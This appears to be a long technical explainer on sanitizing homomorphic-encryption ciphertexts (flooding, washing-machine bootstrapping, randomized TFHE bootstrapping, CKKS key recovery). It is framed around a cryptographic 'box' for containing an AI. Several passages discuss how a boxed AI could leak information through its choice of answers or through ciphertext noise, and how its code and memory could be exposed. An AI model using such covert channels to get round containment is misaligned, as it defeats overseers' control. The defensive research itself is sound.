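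Sanitization preserves whatever message the ciphertext encrypts, so an AI that can choose among several acceptable answers can still send information through its choice. A cloud server has a reason to sanitize, because skipping the step exposes its own function. The evaluator in the box has no secret of its own to protect, so someone else has to make sure that it carries out the step.

### The lattice assumptions after the attacks of 2026

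Security against observers without the key depends on the hardness of LWE or ring-LWE. With bootstrapping, it usually also depends on an assumption called circular security, because the evaluation key contains the secret key encrypted under itself. The hardness of LWE alone does not show that publishing this encryption is safe.

The guarantee of statistical sanitization doesn't depend on such an assumption. If someone broke the encryption and computed the secret key, a sanitized ciphertext would still reveal only its message. But the same person could decrypt any unsanitized working ciphertexts the evaluator still had stored, even years after the run, and read the AI's memory from them.

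AI systems made several discoveries about lattice problems in 2026, but none comes close to breaking homomorphic encryption in practice. The quantum attack on ring-LWE that Anthropic published in November was one of four papers. According to *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026), the other three support the security of lattice-based encryption. CIRG reports that Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, the kind behind plain LWE. It expects improvements to the new attack soon. A cautious builder of a box could therefore choose plain LWE, though it is considerably less efficient.

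There is also a new theoretical attack for ordinary computers. In October, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that certain logic puzzles take exponential time to solve. In *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, Smart (2026) had ChatGPT work out the consequences for ring-LWE when every coefficient of the key is 0 or 1. If the errors lie in a fixed narrow range, the exponent of the running time grows like n/√(log n) instead of n.

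Binary keys are relevant because TFHE's bootstrapping relies on them, as Izabachène notes. But the attack is not currently practical. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the algorithm behind the refutation tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

In July 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a symmetry in the lattice used by HAWK, a candidate for a US signature standard. Because of this symmetry, users would have to double HAWK's key size to get the same security. The Hacker News (2026) reported that HAWK's developers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme. The attack does not carry over to LWE-based encryption, because HAWK relies on a different problem, the Lattice Isomorphism Problem.

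Olejnik and Naskrecki's work may be the more useful warning for sanitization. They report breaks of eight published constructions, and every failure lay one level above the underlying hard problem. One recurring cause was a probability distribution, such as that of a simulator or the errors, that differed from what the designers claimed. Sanitization also relies on a claim about a distribution, so a sanitizer that draws its noise from a slightly wrong one could leak the program's history to the key holder even if LWE is as hard as believed.

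## How does flooding hide the traces, and what does it cost?

The oldest way to sanitize a ciphertext is to add so much fresh noise that the old noise hardly affects the total. Gentry proposed this in 2009, and cryptographers call it flooding, smudging or drowning. The evaluator first adds a fresh encryption of zero, which replaces the publicly visible random vector. It then draws a random whole number f from a wide range and adds it to the b part. This adds f to the noise and doesn't require the key.

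In the earlier toy arithmetic, two ciphertexts of the message 1 had noises of −1 and 6, and fresh noise between −1 and 1 could not hide the difference. Suppose the fresh noise f is instead equally likely to be any whole number from −1,000 to 1,000. The total noise then lies between −1,001 and 999 for the first ciphertext and between −994 and 1,006 for the second. A total below −994 can only come from the first ciphertext, and a total above 999 can only come from the second. Every other total is equally likely in both cases, so it gives the key holder no information. The revealing totals make up 7 of the 2,001 possibilities in each case, so the key holder can identify the ciphertext about 0.35 percent of the time and otherwise has to guess.

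### The smudging lemma

The smudging lemma gives the general bound. Let f be uniform on the integers from −B′ to B′, and let e₁ and e₂ be any two old noises between −B and B. Then the statistical distance between e₁ + f and e₂ + f is at most B/B′.

Each sum is uniform on an interval of 2B′ + 1 whole numbers, and one interval is the other shifted by d = |e₁ − e₂|. We can assume that B is at most B′, because otherwise the bound B/B′ exceeds 1 and holds trivially, since a distance is never more than 1. Numbers in both intervals have the same probability under both distributions, so they add nothing to the distance. Only the first sum can produce d of the remaining numbers, and only the second can produce the other d, each with probability 1/(2B′ + 1). The distance is half the total difference in probability, which is d/(2B′ + 1). Since d is at most 2B, this is less than B/B′.

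If the old noise is below 2²⁰ and we want a distance of 2⁻⁸⁰, then B′ has to be 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Each time we halve the distance again, the fresh noise has to double.

A ring ciphertext needs slightly more noise, because the evaluator must flood each coefficient and the distances add up. With 2,048 coefficients the total distance is 2⁻⁶⁹, and reducing it to 2⁻⁸⁰ takes fresh noise near 2¹¹¹. When the answer fills only one coefficient, the evaluator can avoid the extra noise by extracting that coefficient first, as TFHE does.

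B must be a true upper bound on the old noise. Designers often estimate noise from its typical size, which is risky if a boxed program can set its working values to make the noise unusually large. In the earlier sum of 100 encrypted zeros, the errors could in principle add up to a hundred times a single error, rather than the typical ten times. Making B a thousand times larger to be safe requires only ten more bits of fresh noise.

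### What the extra room costs

Decryption must still work after flooding, so the total noise must stay below half the gap between messages, q/(2t). For one-bit messages (t = 2) and old noise below 2²⁰, a modulus q slightly above 2²² is enough without flooding. Flooding raises this to slightly above 2¹⁰², so each number in the ciphertext takes 103 bits instead of 23.

The larger modulus also weakens the encryption. LWE gets easier as the noise in fresh ciphertexts becomes smaller relative to the modulus, and we can't simply encrypt with more noise, because the computation would enlarge that too. Write α for the ratio of fresh noise to modulus. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the known lattice attacks take about

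2^(n·log q / (log α)²)

steps. When the fresh noise is only a few units, log(1/α) is close to log q, so the exponent is roughly n/log q. To keep it constant, the dimension n has to grow in proportion to the number of bits in q. In our example both grow by a factor of about 4.5, which makes a plain LWE ciphertext about 20 times larger.

The same formula shows how the ciphertext size grows with the security parameter λ. For a statistical distance of 2^(−λ), flooding needs α to be around 2^(−λ), which makes the attack exponent n·log q/λ². For this exponent to be at least λ, the ciphertext size n·log q has to be of order λ³. Without flooding, a ciphertext size of order λ is enough, because α can be as large as one over a power of λ and its logarithm hardly grows. The ratio between the two sizes, λ², would be 6,400 for λ = 80, but this is a poor guide to the overhead in an actual system because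 logarithmic factors matter a great deal at practical sizes.

Kluczniak roughly estimated what flooding would require in TFHE-style schemes. The noise after bootstrapping is about 26 bits long, so 80 bits of statistical security require 106 bits of flooding noise. The message needs some room above that, which brings the modulus to 110 bits, whereas typical TFHE moduli have 32 to 54. With a ring of degree 2¹², the keys would take up 6,278 megabytes, compared with 399 for his own sanitizer, which uses degree 2¹¹. Degree 2¹² still falls short of 128-bit security, which would require 2¹³. Flooding would also need more than four times as many polynomial multiplications as his sanitizer, partly because the numbers are too large for a processor's ordinary arithmetic, and each multiplication would take place in a larger ring.

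An evaluator can avoid some of this by keeping the small parameters for the long computation. It then bootstraps only the final ciphertext into a version of the scheme with a large modulus, floods it there, and shrinks it again before release. This still requires one very computationally heavy bootstrapping and the large keys it needs.

### Schemes that already have the room

Flooding is much less of a problem in BFV and BGV. These schemes often run a whole computation without bootstrapping, so they start with a modulus large enough to hold the noise that builds up over many multiplications. Izabachène writes that the modulus needed for flooding is not an issue for them or for CKKS (where the added noise ends up in the answer), but that it leads to larger parameters in TFHE and similar schemes.

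For example, one parameter set in HElib, a software library for BGV, has ring dimension 16,384 and a chain of 22 successively smaller moduli, with ten steps left after bootstrapping. If each step provides about 7 bits, 70 bits are available for flooding. With 14 of those bits set aside for the errors that the flooding has to cover, the evaluator can reach a statistical distance of about 2⁻⁵⁶ without changing the parameters. This is a weaker guarantee than 2⁻⁸⁰, but it adds almost no overhead.

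Flooding is a sensible default for a short BFV or BGV computation with a few outputs. It is also the usual protection when several holders of key shares decrypt together. Its main drawback is that it leaves little room for further computation on the ciphertext, so the evaluator should flood last.

### Rounding the old noise away

The evaluator can shrink a flooded ciphertext by dividing both of its parts by a constant D and rounding, which turns a ciphertext modulo Q into one modulo Q/D. This operation is called modulus switching and needs no key. It reduces the message's scaling factor and the noise by the same factor, so the message is preserved. The rounding adds a small error. In our example, dividing by 2⁸⁰ takes the modulus from 103 bits back to 23 and the noise from 2¹⁰⁰ to about 2²⁰. (A real choice would leave a little more room for the rounding error.) Further processing can't increase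 a statistical distance, so the short ciphertext hides the computation as well as the long one did.

Rounding can even replace the flooding noise. *Fast Vector Oblivious Linear Evaluation from Ring Learning with Errors* (De Castro, Juvekar and Vaikuntanathan, 2020) uses rounding this way to protect a server's linear function. Suppose we divide 7,342 plus an old noise of 3 by D = 1,000 and round down. The result is 7 with or without the noise. The noise changes the result only if it pushes the number across a multiple of 1,000, for example from 7,998 to 8,001. If the last three digits are random, this happens with probability 3/1,000, and in general an old noise e changes the result with probability |e|/D.

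The evaluator makes these digits random by adding a fresh encryption of zero before it divides. It then no longer needs to draw large noise, and it sends back a small ciphertext. With a 220-bit modulus and ring dimension 2¹³, the customer's encrypted input takes 524 kilobytes and the server's reply only 131. But D must still be about 2⁸⁰ times the old noise, so the modulus must stay as large as for flooding until the final step. The proof that the digits look random also assumes that ring-LWE is hard, so the guarantee is computational instead of statistical.

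The modulus switching that BGV performs after each multiplication hides the noise less well, because D is only about as large as the factor by which that multiplication enlarged the noise. The old noise that remains is then comparable to the rounding error or larger, and a key holder may still be able to detect it.

### Linear functions

Linear functions do not require the large modulus. Suppose a customer holds a number x, a server holds a and b, and the customer should learn ax + b but nothing more about a and b. The obvious BFV computation multiplies the customer's original error e by a, which reveals a just as the earlier weighted sum revealed its weights.

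*More Efficient Lattice-based OLE from Circuit-private Linear HE with Polynomial Overhead*, by De Castro, Kim and colleagues, uses the fact that the server does not have to multiply by a itself. Messages are taken modulo t, so multiplying by any number r with the same remainder as a gives the same message. In the toy example with t = 4, multiplying by 3 or by −1 gave the same message but different noise. The server therefore picks r at random from all the numbers with the right remainder, using a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution centred on zero, and then adds fresh Gaussian noise.

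With e = 2, the noise r·e is one of …, −10, −2, 6, 14, … if a is 3, and one of …, −14, −6, 2, 10, … if a is 1. In both lists the values are 8 apart, and both distributions are centred near zero, so only the exact positions of the values distinguish them. The fresh noise blurs these positions. Once its spread is a few times the spacing, the two resulting distributions are smooth and almost identical, and the remaining difference shrinks faster than exponentially as the spread grows.

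This method needs much less noise than flooding because the random choice of r has already removed the fixed shift that flooding has to hide. With flooding, the distance falls only in proportion to the added noise. In the practical parameter sets, the spread of r is at most about 8t, and the spread of the fresh noise is at most about 8t times a bound on the original error.

For 32-bit messages, the method works with a 104-bit modulus and ring dimension 2¹², while divide-and-round uses 220 bits and 2¹³. De Castro, Kim and colleagues measured 257 kibibytes of communication per run, compared with 769 for divide-and-round. The smaller ring handles half as many multiplications per run, so communication per multiplication falls by about a third.

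The basic method applies to a fresh ciphertext and a function whose coefficients the evaluator knows. According to Izabachène, *Practical TFHE Ciphertext Sanitization for Oblivious Circuit Evaluation* (Hwang, 2025) extends it to ciphertexts that are not fresh. The method on its own is of little use for Christiano's box, because the secret program is encrypted. The evaluator can't choose another number with the same remainder as a secret coefficient, and an interpreter has to multiply encrypted values by each other.

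### When less noise is enough

The methods so far aim to make two computations almost impossible to tell apart. Sometimes it is enough that an attacker can't find a particular secret, such as a long password, and much less noise may then do. Proofs of this kind often use the Rényi divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ by ratios of probabilities instead of differences. In its simplest version (order 2), it is

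R(P‖Q) = Σ P(x)²/Q(x),

which is 1 if the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. For the bent coin P and the fair coin Q it is 0.36/0.5 + 0.16/0.5 = 1.04. The useful property, which follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, is that every event E satisfies

P(E)² ≤ R(P‖Q)·Q(E).

An event that is very unlikely under Q must therefore also be unlikely under P, provided that R is not too large.

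This measure works with Gaussian flooding noise but not with uniform noise. Uniform noise makes R infinite, because the shifted interval contains a few values that are impossible without the shift. If the old noise is at most B and the fresh Gaussian noise has standard deviation σ, R is at most about e^(B²/σ²). For σ = B, this bound is e ≈ 2.718, even though the fresh noise is no larger than the old.

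Suppose a server's computation uses a random 128-bit password and the key holder tries to guess it from one noise value. If the noise were independent of the password, the guess would be right with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. With σ = B, the probability is at most √(2.718 · 2⁻¹²⁸), or about 2⁻⁶³, which is still very small. Higher orders of the divergence improve this bound. For several independent noise values the divergences multiply, so σ has to grow with the square root of their number to keep the same bound. For 2,048 values, σ has to be about 45B, compared with 2⁸⁰B or more for flooding.

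The same noise gives little protection if the key holder only has to decide between two possibilities. If the old noise is either 0 or B and σ = B, the key holder can guess correctly 69 percent of the time. The Rényi bound is useless here because even a blind guess is right half the time. With Q(E) = ½ and R = 2.718, the bound on the probability of success is 1.17, which rules nothing out because it is greater than 1.

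Rényi divergence therefore suits search problems, such as finding a key or forging a signature, in which a blind guess almost never succeeds. It is not enough for the box, where a program that leaks even a single bit is a concern. Hiding that bit requires a small statistical distance between two noise distributions, so that they are nearly indistinguishable.

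## How can a ciphertext be sanitized without large noise?

Flooding needs a large modulus because it hides the old noise in a single step. In 2016 Léo Ducas and Damien Stehlé proposed using several smaller steps, with a bootstrapping between them. Each step adds fresh noise only moderately larger than the old noise, and the next bootstrapping shrinks the total to make room for more. They compared this to soaking and spinning laundry, and Kluczniak calls it the washing machine.

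Gentry had suggested that bootstrapping might give circuit privacy, but ordinary bootstrapping can't do this alone because it is deterministic. The washing machine technique adds randomness between bootstrappings.

### One round of washing

A round consists of three operations, none of which needs the secret key.

1. The evaluator bootstraps the ciphertext, which gives a new ciphertext of the same message with small noise.
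2. It goes through a list of encryptions of zero in the public key and adds, subtracts or skips each one at random. If the list is long enough, this makes the a part of the ciphertext almost perfectly uniform.
3. It adds a random whole number between −B′ and B′ to the b part, where B′ is a few times larger than B, the bound on the noise after the first two operations.

The list in the second operation needs on the order of n·log q encryptions of zero, or about 33,000 for dimension 1,024 and a 32-bit modulus. After that operation, two ciphertexts of the same message differ only in their noise. By the smudging lemma, the third operation brings them within a statistical distance δ = B/B′ of each other.

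Suppose the noise is at most 7 before the third operation and the fresh noise lies between −28 and 28, so it has 57 possible values. The two old noises that are furthest apart, −7 and 7, differ by 14, so the distance after the round is 14/57, just under ¼. A key holder who receives one of the two ciphertexts could still guess which one it was about 62 percent of the time. That is poor protection, but a second round reduces the distance to at most 1/16, and 40 rounds reduce it to at most 2⁻⁸⁰. The total noise never exceeds 35, whereas flooding would need fresh noise of about 7·2⁸⁰ for the same guarantee.

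### Why the distances multiply

Repetition without bootstrapping would achieve very little. If the evaluator added two random numbers between −28 and 28 instead of one, the distance between the worst pair would fall only from 0.25 to 0.23, because the original difference of 14 would still be there.

With bootstrapping, each round multiplies the distance by at most δ. To prove this, assume that one round brings any two ciphertexts of the same message within δ of each other. Let P and P′ be the distributions of the two ciphertexts after some number of rounds, and let d be the distance between them. For every possible ciphertext, take the smaller of its two probabilities. These smaller values add up to 1 − d, so we can write

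P = (1 − d)·C + d·D and P′ = (1 − d)·C + d·D′.

Here C is the part that the two distributions share, and D and D′ are what remains of each. Both ciphertexts come from C with probability 1 − d, and otherwise one comes from D and the other from D′.

Another round applies the same procedure to both distributions. The part they share stays shared, so it adds nothing to the new distance. The rest has weight d and consists of ciphertexts from D on one side and from D′ on the other. The round brings any two of these within δ of each other, and so also the averages over them. The new distance is therefore at most d·δ. Since the distance before the first round is at most 1, it is at most δ after one round and δ^κ after κ rounds.

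The assumption about "any two ciphertexts" holds because of the bootstrapping. The ciphertexts in D and D′ tend to have noise at opposite extremes, such as −35 and 35 in the example, and adding a random number between −28 and 28 to each could never make the two noises equal. Bootstrapping first returns both to noise between −7 and 7. The argument does not use the hardness of any lattice problem, so the guarantee is statistical.

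In the theoretical comparison from the last section, flooding needed ciphertexts whose size grows as λ³. The washing machine uses ciphertexts whose size grows linearly in λ, though it may have to bootstrap them about λ times. In practice, the number of rounds depends on how much room the scheme leaves for fresh noise.

### The estimate for FHEW

Ducas and Stehlé worked out an example for FHEW, the predecessor of TFHE that Ducas designed with Daniele Micciancio. Its bootstrapping leaves noise below about 2²¹ in a 32-bit modulus, with room to add fresh noise of about 2²⁹. This gives δ = 2²¹/2²⁹ = 2⁻⁸, so eight rounds reach 2⁻⁶⁴, ten reach 2⁻⁸⁰ and sixteen reach 2⁻¹²⁸. They estimated that 8 to 16 rounds would take 5 to 10 seconds per ciphertext on one thread of a 3 GHz Intel processor.

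HElib needs only one or two rounds because its larger modulus leaves more room for noise. Its bootstrapping processes 720 ciphertexts at once in an estimated 500 to 1,000 seconds, or about 0.7 to 1.4 seconds each.

The FHEW estimate has a weakness that its designers pointed out themselves. The proof assumes that bootstrapping preserves the message, but with FHEW's parameters it fails with a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁵. A failure can reveal information about the history, because a ciphertext with unusually large noise is more likely to end up with the wrong message. If each round fails with probability p, the bound on the distance becomes

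δ^κ + κ·p.

For ten rounds this is 2⁻⁸⁰ + 10·2⁻⁴⁵, or about 2⁻⁴². Further rounds would make it slightly worse.

Kluczniak came to a harsher conclusion, that rings of dimension 2¹⁰ or less can't provide more than 30 bits of statistical security. Many fast TFHE implementations use rings of this size, and FHEW uses dimension 2¹⁰. He looked for the most reliable parameters he could find at that dimension, accepting slower computation and even somewhat less security against outsiders. Ordinary bootstrapping still failed with a probability of about 2⁻³³, which adds up to about 2⁻³⁰ over eight rounds.

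The errors come from a rounding step inside the bootstrapping, so a larger modulus does not help. The evaluator must round every entry of the ciphertext to one of 2N positions (2,048 for N = 2¹⁰) before it can use the phase as an exponent of X. With four possible messages, decryption tolerates an error of up to 256 positions. Kluczniak's parameters have a binary key with 810 entries, about 405 of them equal to 1, and each 1 adds a rounding error of up to half a position. If all these errors had the same sign, they could add up to about 200 positions.

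The limit of 30 bits may be too pessimistic, since Kluczniak's error formula allows for rounding errors that all have the same sign. Independent errors would mostly cancel and typically add up to only about six positions. But the original FHEW parameters fall short of 80 bits even with the designers' own failure rate of 2⁻⁴⁵.

The washing machine works if the parameters are large enough. With a ring of dimension 2¹¹ and a 48-bit modulus, Kluczniak could add fresh noise of about 2⁴¹, which gives δ = 2⁻¹⁶. Five rounds then reach 80 bits in 2.03 seconds. A second version, which multiplies polynomials in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, has a 36-bit modulus. This leaves less room for noise, so it needs 12 rounds and takes 7.10 seconds.

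### Randomizing the digits

The washing machine removes the traces that a computation leaves in the noise after it has finished. Bourse, Del Pino and colleagues, who gave the earlier example of three encryptions of zero, instead randomize the computation itself so that the noise carries no usable trace of it.

The method starts from the GSW product, whose noise is e₁·G⁻¹(C₂) + m₁·e₂. The first term depends on the second ciphertext through the binary digits of its entries. If the digits can be integers other than 0 and 1, every number has many representations. With the places 1, 2 and 4, for example, we can write 5 in these ways, among others. The noise on the right is for errors of (2, −1, 1) in the first ciphertext.

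| Digits for 1, 2 and 4 | Sum | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1) | 1 + 4 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| (−1, 1, 1) | −1 + 2 + 4 | −2 − 1 + 1 = −2 |
| (3, 1, 0) | 3 + 2 | 6 − 1 = 5 |
| (1, 2, 0) | 1 + 4 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

With ordinary binary digits, 5 always gives a noise of 3, while the number 3, with digits (1, 1, 0), always gives a noise of 1, so the key holder can tell them apart. If the evaluator picks a representation at random, each number gives a wide range of noise values, and the ranges overlap.

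The evaluator draws the digits from a Gaussian distribution, restricted to representations of the right number, and adds one more Gaussian number y to the noise. The total is e·x + y, where e is the list of errors and x is the list of random digits. If the digits have a large enough spread σ, this total is almost exactly Gaussian with spread

σ·√(1 + ‖e‖²),

where ‖e‖ is the length of the error vector. The formula does not contain the number that the evaluator split into digits, so the noise says almost nothing about it.

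The method for linear functions in the last section used the same idea, but it required the evaluator to know the secret coefficient. In this method, the evaluator randomizes the digits of a ciphertext, which it always knows, so the method also works when both factors are encrypted. This makes it suitable for a box with an encrypted program.

Bourse, Del Pino and colleagues proved circuit privacy for circuits whose depth grows logarithmically with the number of inputs. Their proof gives a statistical guarantee without assuming circular security. They did not propose concrete parameters or implement the scheme, so its speed remained unknown.

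### One randomized bootstrapping

Kluczniak moved the random digits into TFHE's bootstrapping. One randomized bootstrapping is enough to sanitize a ciphertext, whatever computation came before, so the evaluator can use ordinary bootstrapping during a long computation and the randomized version only for the ciphertexts it sends out.

The structure of TFHE makes this possible. The table that its bootstrapping rotates starts without any noise. Each rotation step then does two things to the noise:

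- It moves the noise that has accumulated so far to other coefficients, possibly with a change of sign.
- It adds a new term made up of errors from the evaluation key multiplied by digits of the current ciphertext.

The original ciphertext's noise can affect the sum only through the digits, and suitably random digits remove that effect. The secret key bit determines only whether the old noise rotates, which does not matter because the errors have the same distribution in every position.

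At the end, the evaluator extracts an ordinary LWE ciphertext from the constant coefficient. With Kluczniak's parameters, its noise is a sum of about 22 million products, each a key error times a random digit. Once the evaluator adds the extra number y, the result about Gaussian digits applies to this sum. The evaluator then adds a random combination of encryptions of zero, as in the washing machine, to make the ciphertext's a part uniform.

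The extraction matters because no equivalent of the Gaussian result was available for whole ring ciphertexts, and making their *a* part uniform by the known methods would have required more than 32 digits per number. Kluczniak needed only six or nine, and the number of digits largely determines how long bootstrapping takes.

He measured both versions on one thread of an Intel i7-11850H processor, at 80 bits of statistical security. The integer version takes 1.36 seconds, compared with 0.14 for ordinary bootstrapping. The floating-point version takes 1.33 seconds, compared with 0.27. Drawing Gaussian random numbers takes up 79 percent of the integer version's time and 59 percent of the floating-point version's.

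A faster method of drawing them cuts the times to 1.01 and 0.91 seconds. It draws from a continuous Gaussian and rounds to the nearest whole number, which gives a slightly different distribution from the one in the proof. The difference may well be harmless, but the proof doesn't yet cover it. Kluczniak included the method mainly to show how much time a better sampler could save, and left extending the proof to future work.

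The floating-point version raises a similar question, because Kluczniak could not find parameters that avoid all numerical errors in the polynomial products. He counts these errors in his noise estimates, but the privacy proof treats the products as exact. The integer version with the slower sampler is therefore the safest choice for now, and it takes almost no extra time. It needs more memory, with 186 megabytes of encryptions of zero and 213 megabytes of ordinary keys, compared with 69 and 224 for the floating-point version.

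Suppose a boxed program outputs 1,000 characters, encoded as 8,000 bits with one ciphertext per bit. Sanitizing all of the ciphertexts would take about three hours on one thread, or under three minutes on 64 processor cores if the work divides evenly. The distances for the 8,000 ciphertexts add up to roughly 2⁻⁶⁷.

### A much smaller public key

Bourse and Izabachène independently developed two methods for the same problem. The first extends the proof of Bourse, Del Pino and colleagues directly to rings, but some polynomials in a ring have no inverse. If every random polynomial in a row of the evaluation key lacks an inverse, then so does every combination of them, and the result can't be uniform. Using many more digits makes the probability of this negligible, but makes the method too slow for practical use.

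The second method provides a computational guarantee instead of a statistical one. The public key contains one ring-LWE encryption of zero, (A, A·s + e). To make a new encryption of zero, the evaluator multiplies both parts by a small random polynomial r and adds fresh Gaussian noise to each. The first part becomes r·A + e′, which is a ring-LWE sample with r as its secret. Someone who holds the key s still doesn't know r, so this part looks random to them as long as ring-LWE is hard. The noise in the second part gives them some information about r, and the proof has to account for that.

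Bourse and Izabachène's example uses a ring dimension of 1,024, so the public key has only 2,048 numbers. The washing machine and Kluczniak's sanitizer need thousands of encryptions of zero because they use a statistical argument to make the *a* part uniform.

The evaluator also has to add this randomizer only once, at the end of the rotations, whereas Bourse, Del Pino and colleagues added fresh noise after every product. The proof works backwards from the last product. The randomizer makes this product indistinguishable from one in which the evaluator decomposed 0 instead of the actual ciphertext, so we can replace it with that one. The randomizer is still there, so we can do the same with the product before it, and so on back to the first. What remains depends on the answer and the evaluation key, but not on the input ciphertext. Izabachène gives this argument in full and notes that it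 needs only small changes for other FHEW-type schemes.

Bourse and Izabachène report that sanitization then takes almost no more computation than an ordinary bootstrapping, if many Gaussian samples are ready in advance. The evaluator can prepare them while idle, since they do not depend on the ciphertext. It must keep them secret and use each only once, because a key holder who knew them could subtract their effect from the noise.

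Kluczniak cites 3.15 seconds for their ordinary bootstrapping and between 4.68 and 21 seconds for the sanitizing one, depending on how many samples had been prepared in advance. These figures apparently belong to an earlier version, which needed a 677-megabyte key and a new randomizer at every step. They still show that the method is much slower without prepared samples, because the time then goes into Gaussian sampling, as it does in Kluczniak's own implementation.

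The computational guarantee is a disadvantage if someone may keep the sanitized ciphertexts for years, since a better attack on ring-LWE could then expose their history. This may not matter much for a cloud service, but it matters more for a box whose contents might be dangerous.

The small public key also works in the washing machine. Bourse and Izabachène calculate that one round then brings two ciphertexts within about 2⁻¹⁴ of each other, so about six rounds give more than 80 bits. Their example uses a ring of dimension 2¹⁰, for which Kluczniak estimates a limit of 30 bits, so reaching 80 bits depends on the bootstrapping being more reliable than he assumes.

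### Randomizing only the two ends

Earlier sanitizers either repeat the bootstrapping or modify its internal steps. In a method Hwang presented in 2025, the evaluator randomizes the ciphertext once before and once after an unmodified TFHE bootstrapping.

The noise after an ordinary bootstrapping depends on the *a* part of the input ciphertext, so the first randomization replaces that part with a new, independent one. The input's noise can still affect the phase, and through it the output, so the second randomization has to hide any remaining effect.

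With this method, the evaluator can use existing, highly optimized TFHE software without changing its core. Kluczniak's sanitizer spends most of its time drawing random digits in each of its 912 rotation steps. Hwang describes this method's two randomization steps as lightweight. If they take little time compared with the bootstrapping, sanitizing a ciphertext should take not much longer than an ordinary bootstrapping, which would make the method five to ten times faster than Kluczniak's. Izabachène also describes the method as efficient and says it extends to other FHEW-type schemes.

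Hwang's work also includes a way for a client to prove that its public keys are well formed, which matters when the client may be dishonest.

### Sending a garbled circuit instead

The evaluator can also avoid the problem by keeping the final ciphertext c to itself. It builds a circuit that takes only the secret key as input and decrypts c. It then garbles this circuit by replacing the values on every wire with random labels and encrypting the table of every gate. Someone with the labels for one particular input can compute the output but learns nothing else about the values inside.

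The key holder obtains the labels for its own key through oblivious transfer, an additional protocol that hides the key from the evaluator. It then runs the garbled circuit and gets the message without seeing c or its phase. It therefore has no noise to examine, so this approach doesn't need large noise.

This approach requires a lot of communication because the evaluator has to send encrypted tables for every gate of the decryption circuit, which makes the message at least λ times larger than the circuit. The result is also no longer a ciphertext that anyone can continue to compute on. Kluczniak knew of no implementation in 2024. He points out that his own sanitizer and the washing machine follow a similar plan, since they also finish an ordinary computation with a private form of decryption. However, they carry out that decryption under encryption, so the output stays small.

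### Times and guarantees

The table below compares the times that Ducas and Stehlé, Kluczniak, and Bourse and Izabachène obtained for sanitizing one ciphertext. The assumption column lists only the assumptions needed to hide the ciphertext's history from a key holder, not those needed to protect the message from outsiders.

| Method | Guarantee | Assumption | Rounds | Time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
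| Washing machine, original FHEW estimate | Statistical, but only about 42 bits after ten rounds because of failures | None | 8–16 | 5–10 s (estimate) | Intel, 3 GHz, one thread |
| Washing machine, Kluczniak's integer version | Statistical, 80 bits | None | 5 | 2.03 s | Intel i7-11850H, one thread |
| Washing machine, Kluczniak's floating-point version | Statistical, 80 bits | None | 12 | 7.10 s | Same |
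| Kluczniak's randomized bootstrapping, integer version | Statistical, 80 bits | None | 1 | 1.36 s (1.01 s with the unproven sampler) | Same |
| Kluczniak's randomized bootstrapping, floating-point version | Statistical, 80 bits, if numerical errors are harmless | None | 1 | 1.33 s (0.91 s with the unproven sampler) | Same |
| Bourse and Izabachène, apparently an earlier version | Computational | Ring-LWE | 1 | 4.68–21 s, depending on prepared samples | Laptop |

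## What leaks when decryption gives only an approximate answer?

The sanitizers above are meant for exact schemes. CKKS does not round at decryption, so anyone who reads the answer sees the noise too. Someone who also has the matching ciphertext can use that noise to compute the secret key.

In CKKS, the key holder therefore has to hide the noise from recipients to protect the key, and the evaluator has to hide it from the key holder to protect the computation.

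### How CKKS stores real numbers

A CKKS ciphertext with ring degree N holds N/2 complex numbers in slots. To encode them, the sender finds the polynomial that takes these numbers as its values at N/2 particular roots of X^N + 1, then multiplies the polynomial's coefficients by a scaling factor Δ and rounds them to whole numbers. Adding or multiplying two such polynomials adds or multiplies their values at every root, so one homomorphic operation works on all the slots at once. Replacing X^N with −1 doesn't change these values, because X^N equals −1 at each of these roots.

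For N = 2 there is one slot, and the root is i. With Δ = 100, the number 1.37 + 0.52i becomes 137 + 52X. If the noise is 3 − 2X, decryption gives 140 + 50X, and the key holder reads 1.40 + 0.50i.

The argument for accepting this error is that real-world data, such as measurements, contain errors anyway. An exact scheme must keep the message well above the noise, and this separation takes up room in the modulus. CKKS lets the noise overlap the last digits of the answer, so it can compute for longer before bootstrapping.

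### From a published answer to the secret key

Li and Micciancio (2021), in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers*, showed that these last digits can give away the key. In the plain LWE version, a ciphertext is (a, b) with b = ⟨a,s⟩ + m + e, and decryption returns v = m + e. Anyone who has both the ciphertext and v can subtract:

b − v = ⟨a,s⟩ (mod q).

This is a linear equation in the secret key without the error that makes LWE hard, so about n such equations are enough to find the key.

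The toy ciphertexts ((9, 20), 15) and ((30, 11), 55) have phases 50 and 29. If the key holder publishes these phases, an observer can write down

- 9s₁ + 20s₂ = 15 − 50 = 29 (mod 64), and
- 30s₁ + 11s₂ = 55 − 29 = 26 (mod 64).

The only solution is the key, s = (5, 12). An exact scheme would have published 3 and 2, and the observer would still not know the noise. In the ring version, a single ciphertext can be enough, because a·s = b − v stands for N equations. If the polynomial a has an inverse, the key is a⁻¹·(b − v).

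The attack requires no tampering and works even on the result of a long computation. Li and Micciancio give the example of hospitals that upload encrypted patient records to a cloud service under a common key. An investigator at one hospital who requests a legitimate statistic and receives the decrypted result may then be able to decrypt every other hospital's records. According to OpenFHE's *Making CKKS More Secure*, the danger arises only when the key holder publishes decrypted results or shares them with someone they don't completely trust.

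For Christiano's box, this would undo the separation between key holder and recipient. A recipient who has both the raw CKKS answer and the final ciphertext could compute the key and then, with copies of the evaluator's other ciphertexts, decrypt the AI's code and memory.

### Tests on the main libraries

In practice an attacker sees the decoded slots, which the software computes in floating-point arithmetic, and not the polynomial itself. Li and Micciancio re-encoded the slots and rounded the coefficients to whole numbers, which recovers the exact polynomial if the numerical error in every coefficient is below ½.

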